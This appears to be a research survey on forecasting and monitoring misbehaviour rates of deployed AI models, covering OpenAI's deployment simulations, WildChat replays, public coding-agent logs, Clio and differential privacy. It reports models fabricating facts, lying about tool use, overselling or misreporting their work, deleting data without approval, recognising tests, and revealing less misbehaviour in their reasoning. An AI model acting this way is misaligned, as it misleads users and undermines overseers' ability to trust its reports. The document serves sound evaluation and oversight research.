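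These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the hard-prompt tests. All 13 cases concern forbidden content, because the hard-prompt tests didn't cover deception. Three of the hard-prompt tests' six wrong predictions were about extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the tests couldn't show any change. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the hard-prompt tests score 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap.

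Failure rates on hard prompts can move in the opposite direction from rates in ordinary use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in ordinary use. Across all 20 categories, including the ones about deception, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of the large changes.

### Forecasting the rate itself

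Predicting how often an error will occur is harder. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates over 60 combinations of category and model, calculated on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are more than a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the rates in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

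The table shows the seven categories that involve false or misleading statements. Rates are per 100,000 responses, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast off by | Last time's rate off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Misrepresented work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× | 1.0× |
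| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| Claims of work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5× | 1.9× |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though that rate more than tripled. In five of the seven categories, however, the previous release's rate was a better predictor. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate rose. For concealed uncertainty, it predicted an increase that did not occur.

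To compare the two approaches over all 20 categories, the team gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is smallest when the forecast rate p equals the observed rate q. The simulation had the smaller penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was not significantly lower (p-value = 0.66).

Common errors carry the most weight in this average. The 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts worsened the simulation's average more than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts are about nine times as common. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. Its success with lying about tools improved its average nearly as much as fabricated facts worsened it. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few categories, and another release could easily reverse it.

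Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which are the ones that matter. Its estimate was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly built into the comparison, since the previous rate has to be nearly right wherever little has changed. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a developer can't use this pattern to decide which number to trust. A sensible developer would look at both and investigate when they disagree. For GPT-5.4, this would have drawn attention to lying about tools, but also to a predicted rise in concealed uncertainty that didn't occur.

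The simulation gave better estimates than the hard-prompt tests in 6 of 9 categories. The average difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat this result as confirmation because they corrected the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcome.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. When asked for the total price of three items, for example, it might add the prices in the browser tool and present the result as something it had looked up. The arithmetic may be right, but the user could believe the prices came from a current source.

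The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and found that their automated audit would have discovered the behavior beforehand. It was the only new kind of misaligned behavior that they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They call the result limited evidence that the audit works, because it rests on one fairly common behavior.

The method is likely to miss rarer failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it, as used in these experiments, to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Developers still need tests that target such failures.

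Finding calculator hacking was easier than predicting its rate. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 but observed 35.2. The forecast was also well below GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, so a developer who trusted it would have concluded that the problem was almost gone.

### Simulated conditions or changed conversations?

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. It can also fail because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on the openings of its own conversations after release. This gave them three rates to compare for each category:

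- the forecast, from GPT-5.4's responses to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations
- the rerun, from GPT-5.4's responses to openings from its own conversations
- the observed rate, from the responses that GPT-5.4 gave to real users

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and the same simulated conditions, so any gap between them comes from the conversations. The rerun and the observed rate use the same kind of conversations, so any gap comes from the conditions. The two gaps multiply:

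observed ÷ forecast = (rerun ÷ forecast) × (observed ÷ rerun)

If the forecast is 10, the rerun 20 and the observed rate 30, the conversations account for a factor of 2 and the conditions for a factor of 1.5. If the observed rate is instead 10, the forecast is right only because the two factors happen to cancel.

The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. If they had matched real conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in the conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, and the simulated conditions must explain a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software behind ChatGPT, and has since fixed that difference.

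This is encouraging, because developers can improve their software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the study covered a series of similar models. A new model that can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as book flights, would get requests that don't appear in old conversations. Even without such a change, error rates vary while a single model is in use, so the team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

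### Why the model seldom recognizes a replay

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may then behave better than they would with real users. To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could tell, Williams and colleagues showed a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test.

| What GPT-5.2 saw | Share it judged to be a test |
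|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% |

The conventional tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". A replayed conversation has few such signs because a real person wrote the user's messages for their own reasons. When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

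A model can recognize a test when asked but never raise the possibility unprompted, so the team also searched the model's reasoning for passages about how someone might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the responses to two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model schemes or cheats. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the rate in real ones.

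Newer models may be more likely to suspect that a replayed task is a test, at least when they work as agents. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found that its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work. Several models had done the original work, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.76% and 9.6% came from the replay and how much from GPT-6 Astra itself.

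### Replaying an agent's work with simulated tools

A conversation without tools is easy to replay because the model's only input is the text. An agent's work may depend on hundreds of tool calls, and the files, databases and websites behind them change constantly. If a shop replays a refund request from March, the order may have a different status by now. The shop also can't let an untested agent use the real refund tool, since it might pay out money by mistake.

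Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent makes a call, this simulator writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned. They gave it four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results from other conversations
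- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

The original record also helps the simulator reproduce tool failures, such as a service that was briefly down. Agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly, and a simulator whose tools always worked could not test whether the agent admits the failure.

The test of the simulator used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and the new agent ran on GPT-5.5. A judge built on GPT-5.4 was given the shared opening and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Random guessing would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The judge picked it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four.

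A convincing simulation can still be inaccurate. A stock level of 14 looks as realistic as one of 40, but an agent that reads the wrong figure may give a different answer. The team also refined its instructions to the simulator over eight rounds, partly to raise this score, so a new judge might have been harder to fool. Comparing the simulation's error rates with known ones is a more useful check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehavior matched those in the real work to roughly within the margin of error.

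In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), an earlier simulator, which had only the original record and the copy of the code, scored 47.5%. Replays of newer agents were less convincing, scoring 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The drop may be due to the judge rather than a worse simulator, because a stronger judge notices more and may also recognize a new agent by its style rather than by its tools' results.

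### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI used deployment simulation to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 on openings from GPT-5.5's conversations and compared the two simulated rates. Flaws in the simulation that affect both models equally cancel out in this comparison.

The earlier figures show how this can help. The simulation for GPT-5.4 predicted 36.5 harassment violations per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 63.4. The simulation for GPT-5.2 was also too low, at 37.6 compared with an observed 56.0. The two simulated rates imply a fall of about 3%, and applying that to GPT-5.2's observed rate gives 54, much closer to the observed rate for GPT-5.4. The correction doesn't always work. For sexual content, it would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the observed rate of 110.

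| Category | Forecast change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Concealed uncertainty | 10% less common |
| Misrepresented work | About 30% less common |
| Fabricated facts | More common, but not listed among the significant changes |
| Calculator hacking | No cases in the simulation |

OpenAI was not very concerned about fabricated facts because the overall rate was very low and the grader for this category has relatively low precision. Suppose the grader flags 300 responses per 100,000 and only 150 of them contain a fabrication. If the number of flags rises to 330, the extra 30 could all be real fabrications, a 20% increase, or all be false alarms.

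The predicted 10% fall in concealed uncertainty is believable only if the simulation distorts both models in nearly the same way. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median category was off by a factor of 1.5, which is much larger than the predicted change, and chance couldn't explain several of the errors.

### Checks after release

OpenAI has published little about whether its later forecasts came true. It couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much, but it promised to prioritize such checks. Two months later, in the hallucination and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI didn't compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts for ChatGPT with the rates in real use, so the predicted falls in concealed uncertainty and misrepresented work remain unconfirmed.

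A simulation of coding agents' work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real work for employees. This supports the method for agents, though not specifically for false statements.

The GPT-6 Astra card reports another simulation, which used 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Milder flags, which more often concern overstated confidence or false claims of success, fell from 19.46% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% with GPT-6 Astra. These mild flags may matter more for factual reliability than the serious ones, since they still occur in about one task in seven.

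According to the same card, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehavior in its reasoning. The grader for fabricated facts depends on that reasoning, so if a model stopped writing down its doubts, the forecast and observed rates would both fall. The two rates could agree perfectly while users received as many fabrications as before.

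## WildChat: estimating error rates without private logs

Deployment simulation needs the openings of real conversations. Only the company that runs the service has these, and developers seldom share them because they are private. Outside evaluators, such as a university, a regulator or a shop choosing a model, can usually rent the model and send it prompts they write themselves. But those prompts mostly cover errors the evaluators already have in mind, and models often recognize these prompts as tests. Evaluators can instead use conversations that people have agreed to make public.

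Two OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), tested this option in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They replayed public conversations with OpenAI's models and compared the resulting error rates with those in ChatGPT.

### Conversations people agreed to share

The conversations came from WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by putting two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the collection and release of their conversations before starting. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. It removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details before publishing the conversations.

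These conversations differ from the ones people have with agents today. About 59% consist of a single question and answer. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing, 7% for help with coding and 6% for factual information. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in three-quarters of the conversations, so a new model often has to continue from a much weaker model's answers.

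An unusual mix of requests can distort the overall error rate, as it did with the shop's delivery and refund conversations. An evaluator who knows the real mix can correct for this by giving more weight to the factual questions. But weighting cannot account for a task that is missing from the collection, such as issuing a refund through a shop's own software.

WildChat's users are also unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot conversations. A later version of WildChat has almost 4.7 million conversations, and according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one, so the other 5% account for almost half of the conversations.

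The larger version of WildChat is not clearly better for estimating error rates. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in the dataset's later traffic, much of which doesn't look like people chatting, and excludes all data from September 2024 onward.

### How close the estimates came

Sheahan and Carroll picked about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five models each write a new final response. The models were o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A grader running on GPT-5 Thinking checked the responses for 19 kinds of misbehavior, 11 involving harmful content and 8 involving the model's own conduct. The researchers then compared how often each kind occurred with its rate in ChatGPT, which they had estimated from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

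Of the 95 WildChat estimates, which covered 19 categories for each of five models, 95% were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. About five were further off.

If the true rate of an error is 1 in 1,000, an estimate within that range could be anywhere from 0.09 to 11 in 1,000. A service with 50,000 conversations a year would have 50 real errors, but the estimate could be anywhere from about 5 to about 550.

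This margin limits the decisions the estimates can support. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an error occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses. A WildChat rate below about 1 in 11,000 would be fairly good evidence that the error is that rare, and a rate above 11 in 1,000 would be fairly good evidence that it isn't. A rate between those two would not settle the question.

The same applies when the grader finds no errors. If it finds none in 100,000 responses, the rule of three puts the error rate on WildChat below about 0.003%, but the rate in real use could still be 11 times that, or about 0.03%.

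Across all categories and models, the correlation between the rates estimated from WildChat and the real rates was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. As with the correlation for OpenAI's own forecasts, much of this may come from distinguishing common kinds of misbehavior from rare ones.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, once by how often they misbehaved on WildChat and once by how often they did so in ChatGPT. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the models that wrote the original answers did not do this.

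Choosing between two particular models is harder. Williams and colleagues found that replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A buyer who relied on it would pick the worse model more than a third of the time.

### Why the published averages differ

Williams and colleagues, including Sheahan and Carroll, published their own WildChat results in July 2026. They covered only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they also measured how much accuracy an outsider loses without recent private conversations. The average estimate was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's data. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an estimate off by the average factor would be 0.41 or 2.44 in 1,000 with WildChat, and 0.57 or 1.75 with OpenAI's data.

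| Average error factor | Five models, June | Three models, July |
|---|---|---|
| All categories, recent private data | – | 1.75 |
| All categories, WildChat | – | 2.44 |
| Model's own conduct, WildChat, grader sees the reasoning | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Model's own conduct, WildChat, grader doesn't see it | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The factors of 2.44 and 11 don't conflict, because 2.44 is an average and 11 is a limit that only 5% of estimates exceeded. Sheahan and Carroll attribute differences such as that between 3.6 and 2.5 to the additional models in their analysis, and say that the numbers may "vary slightly" as a result.

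The difference is sizable. If both averages weighted each model equally and nothing else changed, the average error for the two additional models, o3 and GPT-5, would be about 5.3. These are the oldest of the five models, so their users' conversations should have been the most similar to WildChat's. The age of the data is therefore probably not the only source of error. An evaluator should expect accuracy to vary by model and not rely on the lower average.

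### Grading without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders normally read the model's private reasoning as well as its answer, but outsiders usually can't see this reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading using only the tool calls and final responses. The average error for the categories about the model's own conduct rose from 3.6 to 4.0. In the July results it rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could have been due to chance.

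The error for concealed uncertainty grew the most, to about three times its previous size. For example, a shop's agent might reason that it isn't sure whether the returns policy covers postage, then tell the customer that it does. A grader needs the reasoning to see that the agent hid its doubt, because the confident reply would look the same if the agent had been sure.

Fabricated facts have the same problem, because OpenAI's definition depends on the model's reasoning. An outsider can instead check each claim against the web or the shop's policy. The resulting rate would include honest mistakes, so it couldn't be compared with OpenAI's fabrication rate. It might be more useful to a customer, though, who is misled either way.

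### The categories closest to agents' work

Sheahan and Carroll consider six of the 19 categories to be the most relevant to agents:

- fabricated facts
- concealed uncertainty
- lying about tools
- misrepresented work
- calculator hacking
- claims of work in the background

They report that the errors for these six categories were about 37 times as large as for the other 13. The six include all four categories that bear most directly on factual reliability, so WildChat is a poor guide to the error rates that matter most here.

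This is probably because WildChat contains little of the work in which these errors arise. An agent can misreport a tool's result only if it has used a tool, and it is more likely to report unfinished work as complete when the task is long. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. Six of the eight categories about the model's own conduct are in the agent group. An error factor can't be lower than 1, so if those six averaged at least 37, all eight would average at least 28, but the reported average is 3.6. Sheahan and Carroll don't explain the difference, but they describe the 37-fold gap as one in "raw" errors. They may have left out the usual adjustment for very small counts, which would let a few rare errors dominate the result.

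The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its size. The six categories also did significantly worse on a score that is designed for rare events and accounts for the effect of chance on small counts. It would be unwise to correct an estimate by multiplying or dividing it by 37, or to treat the factor of 11 as a reliable margin for an agent's false reports.

Even this test didn't examine agents doing long tasks. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where such work is much less common than in Codex. Williams and colleagues say public data would need separate validation for agents. A shop can learn almost nothing from WildChat about how often its refund agent will invent a refund.

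### Fifteen models from four labs

Because WildChat conversations are public, anyone can give the same prompts to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four labs, including OpenAI. The labs have different rules about what their models may say, so the researchers dropped their list of categories and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag responses containing any behavior it judged misaligned. They ranked the models by how often their responses were flagged.

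They compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior, such as deception or resistance to oversight. Eleven models were in both sets of results. Their order was the same for 53 of the 55 possible pairs, and the rank correlation was 0.973.

The agreement is surprisingly close for two such different tests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also shows up in serious situations. Their more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as hallucination and poor handling of uncertainty, may largely determine a model's Petri score. If so, the agreement would provide little evidence about rare and dangerous behavior.

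Some of the agreement may arise simply because newer models do better on both tests, and any two tests with that trend will tend to produce similar rankings. Sheahan and Carroll also identified some unlabeled models in the published Petri chart by their release dates, and a wrong match could have raised or lowered the agreement.

GPT-5.4 may also have been a biased grader. It didn't know which model had written each response, but OpenAI trains its models to follow similar policies, so the grader may have favored responses that followed them. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the grader, only 5 of 105 pairs changed places, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model. But o3 is also from OpenAI and could share the bias. Graders from the other three labs would provide a better check.

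The ranking also doesn't separate factual errors from other failures. A response could count against a model because it contained a false date, helped with something harmful or refused a reasonable request, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they mislead people. Comparing factual errors would require a grader that checks claims, and WildChat has relatively few factual questions to test it on.

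It is also unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models. OpenAI's models wrote all the earlier answers in its conversations, and the comparison with real use covered only OpenAI's models.

### Who can check the estimates

An outsider who estimates an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from WildChat can't tell from the data whether the estimate is off by a factor of 2 or 20. Checking it requires the real rate, which only the developer can measure. The evidence that outsiders don't need private data therefore comes from a company that has it, and outsiders have to trust that company's measurements.

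Williams and colleagues published GPT-5.4's real rates for 20 categories, so an outsider with access to that model could replay WildChat and check the results against them. The check would still depend on OpenAI's figures and on how closely the outsider could reproduce its graders.

The outsider would also have to reproduce the product. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems used in the real conversations. Someone who rents a model directly may not get those systems or ChatGPT's standard instructions, so the method could be less accurate for an outsider than it was in OpenAI's test.

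A developer could make WildChat more useful by publishing, for each category, the ratio of the real error rate to the WildChat error rate. Outsiders could then use these ratios to adjust their estimates for a new model. This works only if the ratios stay about the same from one model to the next, so the developer would have to keep checking them.

A public test set can also become less useful as developers train on it. Zhao and colleagues promoted WildChat partly as training material and used it to train their own model. Training on these conversations could lower a model's error rate on WildChat more than in real use. Testing on new conversations would reduce this risk and better reflect what people now ask.

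### Public records of agents at work

Researchers have begun to publish records of agents' work that include tool calls, nearly all of them from software development. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collection, and *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyzes a third, which comes from the SWE-rebench benchmark.

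| Collection | Size | Source | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions | Developers who chose to publish their logs | Early adopters; about 69% of sessions use Claude Code |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 sessions | Public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub | Nearly all sessions use GitHub's Copilot agent |
| SWE-rebench | 143,209 trajectories | Benchmark tasks | No requests from real users |

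AgentLogs avoids one bias of SWE-chat. Developers had to install a logging tool and save its records to appear in SWE-chat, a requirement that favors sessions that went well. GitHub displays its cloud agents' logs for every public project, so Richards and colleagues could collect them whether the agent succeeded or failed. Private projects are still missing from both.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and another public source. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done, and in 22.6% of them the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time, although developer objections and corrections became less common overall. Like other counts of complaints, this one misses any false report that the developer believed.

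No one appears to have validated any of these collections against a developer's private error rates. Baumann and colleagues made a limited comparison between SWE-chat and statistics Anthropic had published about Claude Code. Agent turns were broadly similar in length, but agents in SWE-chat stopped to ask the user a question much less often than Anthropic had reported. A collection can therefore resemble private use in one respect and differ in another, and neither measure shows how often agents make false claims.

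Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closest to comparing error rates. Transluce, a research organization, used the same grader on SWE-chat and on its own staff's sessions with coding agents. The grader looked for "overselling", in which an agent describes its work to the user more favorably than the evidence supports.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
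| Sessions graded | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The SWE-chat figure is close to the 37% that Yang and colleagues found when they looked for false or unsupported claims in reports from the same collection. This similarity is encouraging because they used a different definition and grader. But predicting the rate among Transluce's own staff from SWE-chat would have given an estimate about six times too high. The two groups probably differed in their tasks, models and instructions, and Transluce's staff are no more typical of all users than SWE-chat's developers are.

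Microsoft, which owns GitHub, could in principle run a fuller test. According to Richards and colleagues, its researchers have analyzed 13.5 million private conversations with GitHub Copilot but released only summary figures. The company could run the same grader on AgentLogs and a sample of the private conversations, then publish both error rates. Outsiders would then know how far to trust the public logs for at least one widely used agent.

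## Clio and other ways to monitor use without reading conversations

Most public logs of agents' work come from open software projects. A bank or a hospital won't publish its conversations, and might not let the agent's supplier read them either. In that case, the supplier has to find out how often the agent is wrong without its staff reading what the agent wrote.

### What suppliers may not read

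Contracts and privacy policies restrict suppliers in several ways, and some leave much less to measure than others.

| Restriction | What it means | What the supplier can still measure |
|---|---|---|
| Business data excluded from research | The supplier may store the conversations but doesn't study them | Errors in consumers' conversations, which may differ |
| Zero data retention | The supplier keeps no text once the agent has answered | Whatever it counts while the agent is working |
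| Data kept on the customer's systems | The supplier never receives the text | Whatever the customer sends back |

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes three studies that used conversations only from the Free, Pro and Max plans, excluding Team, Enterprise and API customers. The studies included coding sessions only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's deployment simulations had similar gaps, so these studies show much more about consumers than about businesses.

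Promises that staff don't read conversations usually have exceptions. Anthropic, for example, lets a small number of authorized employees read conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking its usage policy.

A shop that runs its own agent can read its customers' conversations if its privacy policy allows this. If it has promised not to read them, it faces the same problem as an outside supplier.

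### How Clio works

Anthropic's researchers study conversations they can't read with a tool called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into groups:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private information.
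2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations with similar answers.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A second model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

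Suppose Anna writes to the shop that her refund for order 4471 hasn't arrived. The answer in step 1 might be "asks about a late refund". An analyst would see only the title of a group, such as "Check the status of refunds", and the number of conversations in that group.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Cost is therefore no obstacle to running such a tool on large samples.

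### How accurate and how private it is

To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly.

People also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the model's summaries accurate. The figure was 93% for the half chosen at random. Most of the faulty summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. Agents' tasks are often long too, so a summary may leave out the request that the agent got wrong.

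To test privacy, the team had a model rate text from 5,000 conversations. It found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the group summaries. The last result is weaker evidence than a sample of 5,000 would provide, because the analyst sees groups rather than individual conversations. If groups averaged 100 conversations, as the team assumed when estimating costs, the test covered about 50 groups. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of group summaries could still contain private information.

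### Why patterns of use are not error rates

Anthropic built Clio to show how people use Claude, but it does not by itself check facts. If Clio grouped 4,000 conversations under the title "Explain return rights for online purchases", an online shop would learn what its customers ask about, but not whether its agent told them they had 14 days or 60 to return an item.

Researchers can choose the questions, so they could ask about signs of error. One of Anthropic's examples is how many times Claude corrected itself in a conversation. However, a count of corrections includes only errors that someone noticed, so it has the same bias as users' reports.

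A company could also give the model in step 1 the evidence it needs, such as the returns policy and the order records. The model would then grade the agent's answers, and the tool would report an error rate without anyone reading the conversations. But the minimum group size would hide rare errors. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and the agent invents a refund in 1 of every 1,000. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 invented refunds, too few to report. The company would need a sample of at least 50,000 to expect 50. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, which will protect privacy but hide more errors.

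The wording of the question can also lead the model to report errors that didn't happen. If the question is "What did the agent get wrong?", the model will report some fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable", and warns them against drawing conclusions about harm from questions without one.

### What outside researchers learned

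Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot with Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They studied how people work with Claude, how people feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. None of the groups set out to measure factual errors.

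The pilot exposed a weakness that would also affect a study of errors. A badly worded question can lead to misleading categories, and these mistakes are "hard to catch" because no one can read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups instead tested theirs on WildChat, where they could compare the results with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

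METR found a partial way around this. Its study relied on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI, so it compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study of software developers and found that they were correlated. A company that measures factual errors could similarly run its grader on conversations that experts have already checked, although this can't show that the grader works equally well on the hidden ones.

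### Why layered checks are not a guarantee

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They couldn't, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could plant conversations in the data to make Clio reveal information from someone else's. They ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats mixed with WildChat conversations. An outsider who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover that person's medical history from up to 65% of the medical chats. The model that checks summaries for private information missed major leaks.

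Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the outsider wouldn't know when the sampling would take place and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may know about a study in advance. They also found that the attack succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew. The experiment shows that several imperfect checks can fail together, but it doesn't show that anyone's data has leaked from the real system.

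### A mathematical limit on what a result can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on a single conversation. The definition compares two sets of data that are identical except that one has an extra conversation. As Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, set it out, a method is differentially private if, for every possible set of results:

probability with one set of data ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

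The inequality must hold in both directions. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions and can be zero.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If the shop has a 10% chance of publishing a count of 80 errors with Anna's conversation in the data, the chance without her conversation must be between 3.7% and 27%. Someone who sees the count therefore learns little about whether Anna wrote to the shop or what she said.

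To achieve this for a count, the shop adds a random number, called Laplace noise, with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the noise is within 3 of zero about 95% of the time. The effect on an error rate depends on how many conversations the rate covers. The table assumes a true error rate of 2%, one conversation per customer and a sample size that the shop has fixed and published. Both errors are standard deviations in percentage points.

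| Conversations checked | Sampling error | Error from privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.22 | 0.035 |
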